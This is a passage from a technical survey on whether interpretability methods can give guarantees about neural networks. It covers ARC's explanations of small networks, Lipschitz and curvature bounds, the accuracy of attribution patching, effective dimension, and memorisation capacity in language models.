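For two numbers, the network has ten weights and must find the smaller one. Its output is made of linear pieces, so the researchers examined each piece. In all but two, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients prove that the answer is right. In the other two, the network compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048. It errs only when the two numbers are nearly equal, and the geometry gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This agrees closely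 with the measured rate, and sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

The researchers also ask whether an explanation accounts for everything that training did. They count the bits of coincidence it leaves unexplained, including any surprising facts that it checks but doesn't explain. For the ten-weight network, these checks amount to about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients, and 22 for two near-equalities. The researchers still consider the explanation a full understanding, because training plausibly had to select the weights about that precisely.

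The network for three numbers has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every piece would no longer count as a full explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to combine cases. Their estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and they think they more or less understand the network.

The researchers have not managed to prove the behaviour of a network with 16 neurons and 432 weights from its structure. The network takes ten numbers as input and has an accuracy of 95.3%. One neuron approximately stores the largest positive number so far, excluding the most recent, and four others compute related quantities. The remaining 11 neurons mostly have denser connections that the researchers could not untangle. They also had no good way to handle the errors in their approximations, and these errors grow for the more complicated neurons.

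They did use the same idea to design by hand a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But this does not explain why the trained network works, because they could not match most of its neurons to those of the hand-built one. The Alignment Research Center says it would be a major research breakthrough to produce an estimate for the 432-weight network as efficiently as sampling does. Language models, which have billions of weights, can easily perform the same task.

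The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, acknowledges that the center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using structure to correct an estimate. It also describes a worst case that would defeat any method that uses only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A network scrambled this way would still have structure, but no efficient method could find it. The center therefore plans to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

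This plan assumes that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director estimates a less than 50% chance that this is true, and about a 10% chance that the center will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers.

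## Measurements of local smoothness in large models

A guarantee based on smoothness would require only a limit on how fast a network's output changes, or on how fast the output's slope changes, near the inputs of interest. It would not require an explanation of the network, which the Alignment Research Center could not produce for one with 432 weights. Researchers can estimate both rates of change for networks with billions of weights.

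### Upper bounds, lower bounds and approximation error

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so researchers usually bound it. For an upper bound, they multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. For a lower bound, they compute the gradient at many data points and keep the largest. Another approach is to move a stated distance from an input and compare the network's output with a linear prediction.

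The two bounds can be very far apart. Suppose a network has two inputs and two layers. The first layer multiplies one input by 100 and the other by 0.01, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a change by a factor of 100, so the upper bound is 10,000. But the network returns its inputs unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. With ten such pairs of layers in a row, the upper bound would be 10⁴⁰ and the Lipschitz constant would still be 1.

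The lower bound can miss steep places between data points. The function x + 50 max(0, x − 1) − 50 max(0, x − 1.01) has a slope of 51 between 1 and 1.01 and a slope of 1 everywhere else. If no data point lies in that interval, the lower bound is 1. A proof therefore has to use the upper bound, even when the lower bound is much closer to the true value.

### Image classifiers

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed both bounds for ordinary trained networks. For a toy ReLU classifier of points in a square, they could also check a million points spread over the whole square. The largest gradient was 135.8 at a training point and 144.2 at any point they checked, and the upper bound was 389.1.

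For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, the bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training.

Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is the realistic one. For a smaller relative of ResNet50, they took the 1,000 images with the largest gradients and blended them into a million new ones. Gradients were larger on the blends than on ordinary images, but less than twice as large. This is good evidence about inputs near the data, but weaker evidence about inputs such as the black image that Integrated Gradients often uses as a baseline.

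Training made their networks less smooth. The largest gradient grew 63-fold during training in a network with hidden layers of 256 neurons, and 40-fold in one with hidden layers of 65,536. Some growth is unavoidable, since a classifier has to change its answer between classes and a random network's output barely changes. But smoothness differs from simplicity bias, part of which is present in random networks and survives training. Trained networks may still be smooth enough for a guarantee, even though training reduces their smoothness.

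### Attention

Upper bounds are harder to find for transformers. An attention step averages the values of different tokens (words or pieces of words), using weights that the softmax function computes from a score for each token. The scores are products of token values, so the weights change faster when those values are larger.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs, which means that no single number limits how fast its output can change. For example, suppose three tokens have the values x, R and −R, and the first token gives each one a score of x times its value. At x = 0, the slope of the first token's output with respect to x is (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and grows without limit as R increases.

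Real transformers usually normalise activations before attention, which keeps attention's inputs bounded. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that on bounded inputs the Lipschitz constant of self-attention grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. For some long inputs, the local constant is much smaller than this bound. When every token is the same, for example, it does not grow with length. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds that hold for every input and do not depend on its length.

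The upper bound on a transformer's Lipschitz constant also grows exponentially with depth. Each block adds its output to its input, so a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can double a change. A model with 32 layers has 64 such blocks, which gives a bound of 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Budzinskiy and colleagues note that the bound necessarily grows this way unless someone modifies the connections or weights, as *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) does.

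Bounds for single operations can be quite accurate. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) reports measured values of 0.4995 on attention scores from Qwen3 and 0.4999 on scores from GPT-2. Real inputs can therefore come very close to the worst case for this step, though not necessarily in every layer at once.

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) gives a local bound for softmax of p(1 − p + q), where p is the largest attention weight and q is the second largest. The bound is 0.5 when two tokens share the attention equally, 0.02 when the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.001 when 1,000 tokens share it equally. In a large vision transformer, this bound was on average 3.5% above the true value, while an earlier bound was 85% above it. A local bound that uses a network's activations can therefore be much tighter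 than one that uses only its parameters, but it holds only near the input used to compute it.

### Predicting the effect of replacing an activation

Language models provide a more direct test, because researchers often use a linear approximation to search them for circuits. In activation patching, researchers replace one component's activation on a prompt with its value from another prompt and measure the change in the output. Each replacement takes a separate run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion possible single-neuron replacements for a 70-billion-parameter model and a 1,024-token prompt.

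Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient computation. If M is the output score, a the activation and δ the change to it, then

estimated effect = ∇M(a)·δ, and true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a).

The difference between the two measures how far from linear the model is over the distance between two real activations. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, the error of the linear approximation is at most β|δ|²/2, as in the bound for feature attributions. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proves a version of this bound for interventions at several places at once. The theorem requires a limit on curvature throughout the region, which still has to be found.

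Kramár and colleagues identify two ways the estimate can miss an important component, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose a token's attention score is 10 higher than the only other token's, so its attention weight is 0.99995 and the slope of the weight is almost zero. If the replacement lowers the score by 12, the weight falls to 0.12, but the linear estimate predicts a fall of only 0.0005. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

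The other problem is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. An error of 5% in the indirect part can reduce the estimate to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true effect. AtP* reduces this problem by repeating the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time switched off. Even without these fixes, attribution patching found important components with less compute than any alternative tested in the AtP* paper.

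In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors of attribution patching in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each model and task, they divided the average error on the five components with the largest true effects by the range of true effects. The error was 15–22% for indirect object identification, 7–44% for completing a range of years with a later year, and 42–69% for recalling facts. It did not clearly rise or fall with model size.

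They also corrected the estimates using the curvature at a, either in one step or in five smaller steps along the way to a + δ:

| Model and task | Gradient only | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
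| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In the first two rows, the model is curved but fairly smooth, and a few measurements of its curvature describe it well. In Pythia-410M, the replacement is so large that the curvature at the starting point is misleading, and the one-step correction more than doubles the error.

The results for facts are harder to interpret. Adding up slopes along the whole path must give the true effect if the steps are small enough, yet most of the error remains. Very sharp changes along the path could explain this, but they would probably affect Integrated Gradients and the five-step correction differently. On the smaller models, Integrated Gradients with ten steps leaves almost the same error as the five-step correction (40.6% and 40.7% for Gemma-2-2B). A mismatch in how the experiment measured the true effects seems at least as likely.

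Most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network rather than from the component itself. Zhang and Wang found that the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. So examining a component alone isn't enough to judge whether an estimate about it is reliable.

Attribution patching can recover most of a circuit despite large errors in some of its estimates. In GPT-2, it found 19 of the 20 attention heads that matter most for identifying indirect objects. It missed the head with the 7th-largest effect, which it ranked 27th because it underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4.

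Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error, and that components tended to have similar errors on different prompts. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, they measured 256 neurons per layer exactly and used a sample of these to correct the rest. This left an error of 0.6% to 1.3% of the total effect.

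The amount of exact measurement required depends heavily on the task. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in a layer, checking the neurons with the largest estimates reduced the error to 1% after 32 checks for subject-verb agreement, but took 5,664 checks for facts. The same model can therefore be nearly linear for one task and not for another.

### Exact linearity at one point

Some claims that language models are locally linear concern a single input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructs a linear map that reproduces a model's output on a given prompt almost exactly, for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Golden obtains this map by treating some input-dependent factors as constants when computing the gradient.

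If a linear map exactly matches a model's output at one input, that is not evidence about what happens when the input changes. For example, treating one of the two factors in x² as the constant 3 gives the linear map 3x, which correctly gives 9 at x = 3. At x = 4, however, the map gives 12 while the function gives 16. Even at x = 3, the map's slope is 3 while the function's is 6. Such a map can still be useful for breaking down a prediction that the model has already made.

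*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) gives evidence of smoothness over a distance in activation space. It approximates each layer of Gemma-2-2B by a linear map and uses the maps to calculate how to steer the model's activations towards a target. In ten test runs, the errors stayed within the theoretical bound. The layers' slopes were also similar across activations from related prompts, such as those about dogs. However, ten runs on related prompts is a small sample, and a controller that can correct itself at every layer needs less accurate approximations than a prediction through the whole model does.

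### Stable regions with sharp borders

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) blended two prompts' activations after the first layer in 50 small steps, from entirely the first to entirely the second. At each step, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the output had moved.

When Janiak and colleagues gradually moved a model's activations from those for "The house at the end of the street was very" to those for "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, and then hardly changed again. Between prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. They conclude that activations lie in stable regions separated by sharp borders, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region.

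They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models. In models with random weights, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The jumps appeared during training and were sharper after more training and in larger models. Training therefore seems to make a model flatter around real activations and steeper between them, so the average slope is a poor measure of its smoothness.

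*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) traces the jumps in GPT-2 Large to its multi-layer perceptrons. Holding their outputs constant removed the flat regions completely, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The slopes of the perceptrons peak at the border in successive layers, and these peaks compound roughly by multiplication. If every layer multiplied changes by 1.2 at the border and by 0.9 elsewhere, changes at the border would be about 5,600 times larger than elsewhere after 30 layers.

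Newer models have similar regions. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found a barrier of high sensitivity between pairs of real activations, but not between artificial activations with similar statistics. Measurements at artificial activations can therefore make the space between real activations look smoother than it is.

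The size of a stable region also depends on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations in six models until the output changed by a set amount. By one measure, the most sensitive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least. Directions associated with a concept, such as gender or wealth, were slightly more sensitive than mixtures of two of them. By the paper's fitted formula, an even mixture needed only about 5% more rotation to change the output as much. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to the pattern of stable regions, but Gemma-2-9B, one of the six models here, had them.

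Within a stable region, a small change to an activation has a small and fairly predictable effect. But replacing a whole activation with one from an unrelated prompt will probably move it into a different region, and the slope at the starting point does little to predict this. The same problem arises in the proof about feature attribution, where the function has a bend that its slope at the starting point doesn't reveal.

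### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to change the network's answer. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) write in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* that an enormous research effort had not solved the problem.

These examples can occur even in a linear function, which has no curvature. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a network's score is linear in these numbers, with a slope of 0.001 or −0.001 for each. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds about 1.5, while changing each by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the score by only 0.004. The function's Lipschitz constant is only 0.39.

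Adversarial examples are evidence that many small changes can add up to a large effect, but not that gradients are unreliable. An attack that follows the gradient succeeds because the gradient predicts the output well enough over the distance the attack moves the input. Adversarial examples also show that testing a network with random changes can badly underestimate its sensitivity, and that an explanation that holds for one image may fail for another that looks identical.

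Bastounis and colleagues prove that for some classification problems, training a fixed architecture produces a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist for the same problem. This weakens the hope that training avoids bad cases. The theorem does not measure how unstable any particular network is, and it covers classifiers rather than language models.

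### The distance over which a guarantee could hold

If a network's slope is at most L, its output changes by at most Lr within a distance r. The bound proved for Khromov and Singh's small classifier is tight enough to be usable. It is 2.7 times the largest slope they found in the square, so guaranteeing that a test detects whether a feature matters would take about 2.7 times as many queries as the true slope seems to require.

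For ResNet50, the proved bound is useless at any practical distance. If the largest gradient on the data were 1, an upper bound 40 orders of magnitude higher would limit the change in output to 0.1 only within a distance of 10⁻⁴¹. Using the measured gradient instead would give a manageable number of queries, but the result would be an estimate that depends on the network being no steeper anywhere nearby.

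For language models, the natural unit of distance is the gap between an activation and its replacement. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the linear estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at the starting activation. If an investigator moves only a fraction t of the way to the replacement, the linear term shrinks by t and the curvature term by t², so the ratio becomes tR. With R = 0.3, their suggested threshold for distrusting an estimate, the error from curvature stays below 10% of the estimate for the first third of the way. For the GPT-2 head with the underestimated effect, R was 1.32, so it stays below 10% for only the first 8%.

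These distances ignore changes in curvature. Zhang and Wang also give a bound that accounts for these changes, but they estimated its constant from only three points on each path. The resulting bound failed in 18% of cases in GPT-2 and 5% in Gemma-2-2B, so it is not a true upper bound. R also describes only one direction, and a guarantee for every direction would have to use the most sensitive one.

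The measurements therefore support statistical claims about small changes, for example that a gradient usually predicts the effect of moving part of the way to another real activation. Over the full distance, the gradient's predictions need exact checks, at least for tasks like recalling facts. A proof for even a small region would need an upper bound on slope or curvature there, computed from the activations in that region rather than from a product of norms. The verifiers that Hadad and colleagues used compute such bounds for small vision networks, but no measurement described here gives one for a whole language model.

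## Measurements of effective dimension and description length in large models

A limit on slope is much more useful when few directions matter, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of relevant features. Researchers have measured the effective dimension of trained networks in several ways, with results from 13 to more than half a million. These results are easy to misread because they count different things. Some count how many numbers someone has to adjust to teach a model a task. Others count the directions in weight space along which the loss curves steeply, or the directions that a layer's activations occupy. A separate line of work measures how many bits it takes to describe the model. All these measures can give very different sizes for the same model.

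### Training in a random subspace

Suppose 1,000 weights have zero loss whenever the first 100 add up to 1, the next 100 add up to 2, and so on up to 10. The weights have to meet only ten conditions, so the solutions form a flat set with 990 dimensions. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, call the number of conditions, here 10, the intrinsic dimension of the problem.

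Nobody can count the conditions directly for a real network, so Li and colleagues estimate their number by experiment. They fix random starting weights θ₀ and choose d random directions in weight space, which form the columns of a matrix P. They then train only a list z of d numbers, which determines all the weights:

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

They repeat this with increasing d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. The method works because a random d-dimensional slice of a D-dimensional space almost always meets a flat s-dimensional set when d + s is at least D. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random plane almost always crosses a given line, but two random lines almost always miss each other. In the problem with ten conditions, training succeeded once d reached 10.

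| Network and task | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 199,210 | 750 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 44,426 | 290 |
| Convolutional, MNIST with shuffled pixels | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| Fully connected, MNIST with random labels | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Convolutional, ImageNet | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |

Intrinsic dimension depends much more on the data than on the size of the network. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 and the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33. One network needed 190,000 numbers to memorise random labels but only about 750 for the real ones. Convolutional networks, which detect local patterns, lost their advantage when Li and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random way.

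The 90% threshold is lenient. Li and colleagues found that matching a well-tuned network completely can take almost as many dimensions as there are weights. The ImageNet result is also high, at more than 40% of the weights. But the method can overestimate what a task requires. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes by a Generalized Notion of Co-dimension* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the optimiser and the chosen tolerance. In its experiments, networks often reached a low loss with fewer parameters if training continued after their smallest weights were removed.

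A network with low intrinsic dimension has a short description. For the MNIST network, the 750 trained numbers and two random seeds take up 3.2 kilobytes, compared with 793 kilobytes for the full list of weights. But this description is no easier to understand than the weights. Each of the 750 numbers shifts nearly every weight by a random amount, so none of them corresponds to a part of the computation.

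### Fine-tuning with very few parameters

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a trained model to a task. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the random-subspace method to fine-tuning by setting θ₀ to the trained weights. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 numbers to learn to recognise paraphrases and 774 to recognise duplicate questions. The smaller and older BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 on the same tasks.

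The threshold was again 90% of full performance, which is not very demanding for a yes-or-no task. If full fine-tuning gives 90% accuracy, the threshold is 81%, and guessing gives 50%. The trends are more informative than the absolute numbers. Larger models tended to need fewer dimensions, and in a model that Aghajanyan and colleagues trained from scratch, the number fell steadily during pre-training (the initial training on a large body of text).

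Most current work uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead of random directions. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-1 update has 8,192. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that rank-1 updates match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely.

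This is less surprising given how little information the reward supplies. One of the experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If the reward only marks an attempt as right or wrong, it carries at most one bit, so the run supplies at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 update had about 3 million parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce given answers, every word of an answer carries information. LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning in that setting once the data exceeded its capacity.

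*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the update much further. The method combines each layer's main directions using fixed random matrices and lets many layers share the same few trained numbers. Training 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83%.

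The size of the gain is uncertain, because another table in the same paper uses a baseline from earlier work that puts the model at 88.2% before this training. That would leave a gain of less than four points on these problems. The same table also covers harder tests, where training 13 parameters raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. So the effect seems real even if the headline figure exaggerates it. The results cover only mathematics, and Llama models improved less from such small updates than Qwen models, whose pre-training data may have included similar problems.

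### A small change to a large model

As one explanation, Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contains the knowledge it needs and fine-tuning only changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) mentions a similar interpretation of an earlier result, in which training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered half the gain from fine-tuning.

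If this is right, we can infer little about the size of the model itself from the fine-tuning dimension. A phone can store its menu language setting in a few bits because it already holds all the translations. Similarly, 26 bytes can select one of at most 2²⁰⁸ variants of Qwen2.5-7B, but describing the chosen variant in full still requires the model's 7.6 billion original weights, which take about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

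Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity of a LoRA update separately from the knowledge in the model it modifies. They trained updates to memorise random sequences, on a small pre-trained model and on a copy with random weights. With the scale of the output made trainable, the update stored 2.96 bits per trained parameter on the pre-trained model and 3.23 on the random one. Pre-training therefore doesn't give an update more room for arbitrary information, but it does reduce the amount of information a useful task requires.

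A change described by few parameters can still affect many components. The 13 shared numbers alter weight matrices throughout the model, and a circuit that explains the change could include any of those matrices. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that even unrestricted reinforcement learning makes changes of very low rank, but a rank-1 change to a matrix can affect every neuron it feeds. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) finds that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure even when they perform equally well.

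A low fine-tuning dimension could still help an investigator find out what fine-tuning changed. If 13 numbers describe the change, the investigator can vary each one and observe the effects. This would explain how the two models differ, but not how either one works.

### Directions of high curvature

The loss usually curves much more steeply along some directions in weight space than along others. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, 2018) found that, soon after training begins, the gradient lies mostly in a few directions of highest curvature, about as many as there are classes in the data. For a classifier with ten classes, this suggests that training might take place in only about ten dimensions.

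Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested whether training depends on the high-curvature directions by changing the updates during training. The training loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of each update in those directions, but training worked as well as before when they removed that part. They observed similar behaviour with large learning rates, momentum and adaptive optimisers.

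A loss with two weights shows how the gradient can point mostly in a direction that contributes nothing. Let

L = 50x² + y²/2,

and start at x = 0.1 and y = 3, where the loss is 5. The gradient is (100x, y) = (10, 3), so 92% of its squared length lies along x. With a learning rate of 0.02, each step turns x into x − 2x = −x and y into 0.98y. The first weight jumps back and forth between 0.1 and −0.1, while the second slowly approaches zero. After 100 steps the loss is 0.58, and the whole reduction came from y. If we keep only the x part of each update, the loss stays at 5 forever. If we keep only the y part, it still falls to 0.58.

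*Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that high-curvature directions matter because random fluctuations along them push training towards weights where the loss curves less. It accepts that updates in these directions make no meaningful progress.

The number of steep directions is therefore not the effective dimension of what a network learns. Any method that ranks directions by size and discards the small ones also risks losing much of what was learned, since here most of the learning took place in directions that looked negligible.

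### The local learning coefficient

Curvature also doesn't distinguish between kinds of flat direction. Take three possible losses for a single weight w near zero: w², w⁴ and a constant 0. The last two have zero curvature at w = 0. But if the loss may rise by at most 10⁻⁸, w must lie within 0.0001 of zero for the first loss and within 0.01 for the second, and it can take any value for the third. Specifying a weight between −1 and 1 to that precision takes about 13, 7 and 0 bits respectively.

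The local learning coefficient, λ, captures this difference. It measures how quickly the volume V of weight settings that are nearly as good as the trained one shrinks as the tolerance ε becomes smaller. Apart from a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ for some constant c.

The three losses have λ = 1/2, 1/4 and 0. If a network has D weights and its loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is D/2, so we can read 2λ as an effective number of weights. In the earlier example abx, where only the product of a and b matters, the two weights together add 1/2 to λ, the same as a single ordinary weight.

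Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to description length. They consider a sender who first describes a model and then uses it to compress n data points. They prove that some code of this kind is only about λ log n longer than the best code possible for someone who knows the true distribution. A less formal version of the argument applies to rounding the weights of a network. It predicts that the number of bits needed per weight is about

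(λ/D) log₂(1/ε).

They tested this link on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed more values. The relationship was nearly linear (R² = 0.98) over a large range of training checkpoints, although the fits leave out some checkpoints.

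The tolerance was generous, since an increase of 0.5 in the loss means that the model's typical probability for the correct next word falls by about 40%. The estimates of λ are also uncertain. They are made by sampling weights near the trained ones, with a preference for low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The result depends on the sampler's settings, and nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. So the experiment is good evidence that the estimate tracks compressibility, but weaker evidence about the absolute number of effective weights.

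In these models, λ increased during training and the models became harder to compress. In the experiment by Aghajanyan and colleagues, the fine-tuning dimension decreased during pre-training. The two results come from different models but are consistent. As a model learns more, it takes more bits to describe and fewer bits to adjust. Inferring from the low fine-tuning dimension that pre-training simplifies a model would therefore get the direction of the change wrong.

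### Error bounds from short descriptions

A short description does give one kind of guarantee. Suppose someone fixes a way of describing classifiers in K bits, and training then picks one of them using n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on the examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The bound holds because there are at most 2ᴷ classifiers. For any one of them, the chance that its accuracy on the examples is much higher than its true accuracy falls exponentially with n. If n is large enough compared with K, it is unlikely that any of the 2ᴷ has such a gap.

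Aghajanyan and colleagues use intrinsic dimension to derive a bound of this family for fine-tuned language models. Their bound does not include the total number of weights, and the simple formula above shows how much this helps. Recognising duplicate questions took 774 numbers, or 12,384 bits at 16 bits each, and there were about 363,000 examples. With δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.11, so the error rate on new questions is at most 11 percentage points higher than on the examples. If the description had to include all of the model's roughly 335 million weights, the last term would be about 72, and the bound would be useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

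A low dimension does not always make the bound useful. On the paraphrase task, a dimension of 207 and 3,700 examples give a bound of 0.56, which is worse than guessing. The bound also assumes that the pre-trained weights were fixed in advance, which is true only if pre-training did not use the fine-tuning examples.

For the pre-trained model itself, K must cover the whole model, but there is also far more training data. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits. If it learned from 15 trillion independent tokens and error were measured as right or wrong, the last term would be about 0.05. Tokens in the same document are not independent, and the usual loss of a language model has no upper limit, so a proof needs more than this formula. Still, the calculation suggests that such a bound could be informative even for a model with a very long description.

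A bound of this type limits the average error on data like the training data. It doesn't show how the model arrives at its answers or what it does on unusual inputs. A description can also be short enough to prove the bound but still be unreadable, as with the 750 random directions for MNIST.

### How much a model can memorise

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how many bits a language model can hold by training it on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits (log₂ 2,048), so a sequence contains 704 bits, and no general rule can shorten it. If a trained model can compress one of its training sequences to 200 bits, it must have stored the other 504.

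They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on increasingly large sets of such sequences. The total number of stored bits rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 stored bits per weight, so nearly all the extra precision went unused.

The number of bits a model stores per weight varies between experiments. Tan and colleagues measured 3.95 bits per weight when they trained all the weights of a small pre-trained model on random sequences. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight for facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per weight for another family of small transformers trained on random labels. These rates are lower bounds on what the architectures could hold, because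 training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This extrapolates to a model 400 times larger than the largest one used for the estimate. Morris and colleagues put the training data of a recent model with 8 billion weights at 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. The model has room for only one bit per 520 tokens, so it cannot have memorised most of its training data.

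But 3.6 gigabytes is far longer than any explanation a person could read. As plain text, it would fill about 6,000 books of 100,000 words each. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need almost 14 years to finish them. By the counting argument from the first section, few models filled to that capacity could have a much shorter complete explanation.

The figure limits how much arbitrary content a model can store, and a model trained on real text may store less. When Morris and colleagues trained models on text, the models first memorised individual passages. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about each passage and relied more on general patterns. An explanation could also reasonably treat memorised facts as a lookup table and describe only how the model finds and uses them. That explanation would be incomplete, so a guarantee based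 on it would have to include a proof that the omitted details cannot matter much.

### Bounding the influence of discarded detail

Scale-aware interpretability, the research programme of Greenspan and colleagues, aims at proofs of this kind. It borrows from renormalisation, a family of physics methods for replacing a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that gives the same large-scale predictions. For instance, an engineer can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and density without tracking individual molecules.

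To apply this idea to a network, an investigator would choose a behaviour to measure, the largest acceptable error in it, and an ordering of the network's features from coarse to fine. For a safety question, the behaviour might be how likely the model is to deceive its user. The method would keep the coarse features and discard the rest. It would guarantee that, as long as the coarse features stayed fixed, changing the discarded ones could not change the behaviour by more than the acceptable error.

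Activations are a natural place to look for such an ordering because they vary very little along many directions, but the number of high-variance directions is a poor measure of how many matter. Suppose one direction varies between −10 and 10 and another between −0.01 and 0.01. The second has a millionth of the variance, but if the next layer computes the first plus 2,000 times the second, the second has twice as much influence on the result. Greenspan and colleagues list a similar way their approach could fail, in which features shrink as the description becomes coarser but still decisively affect large-scale behaviour.

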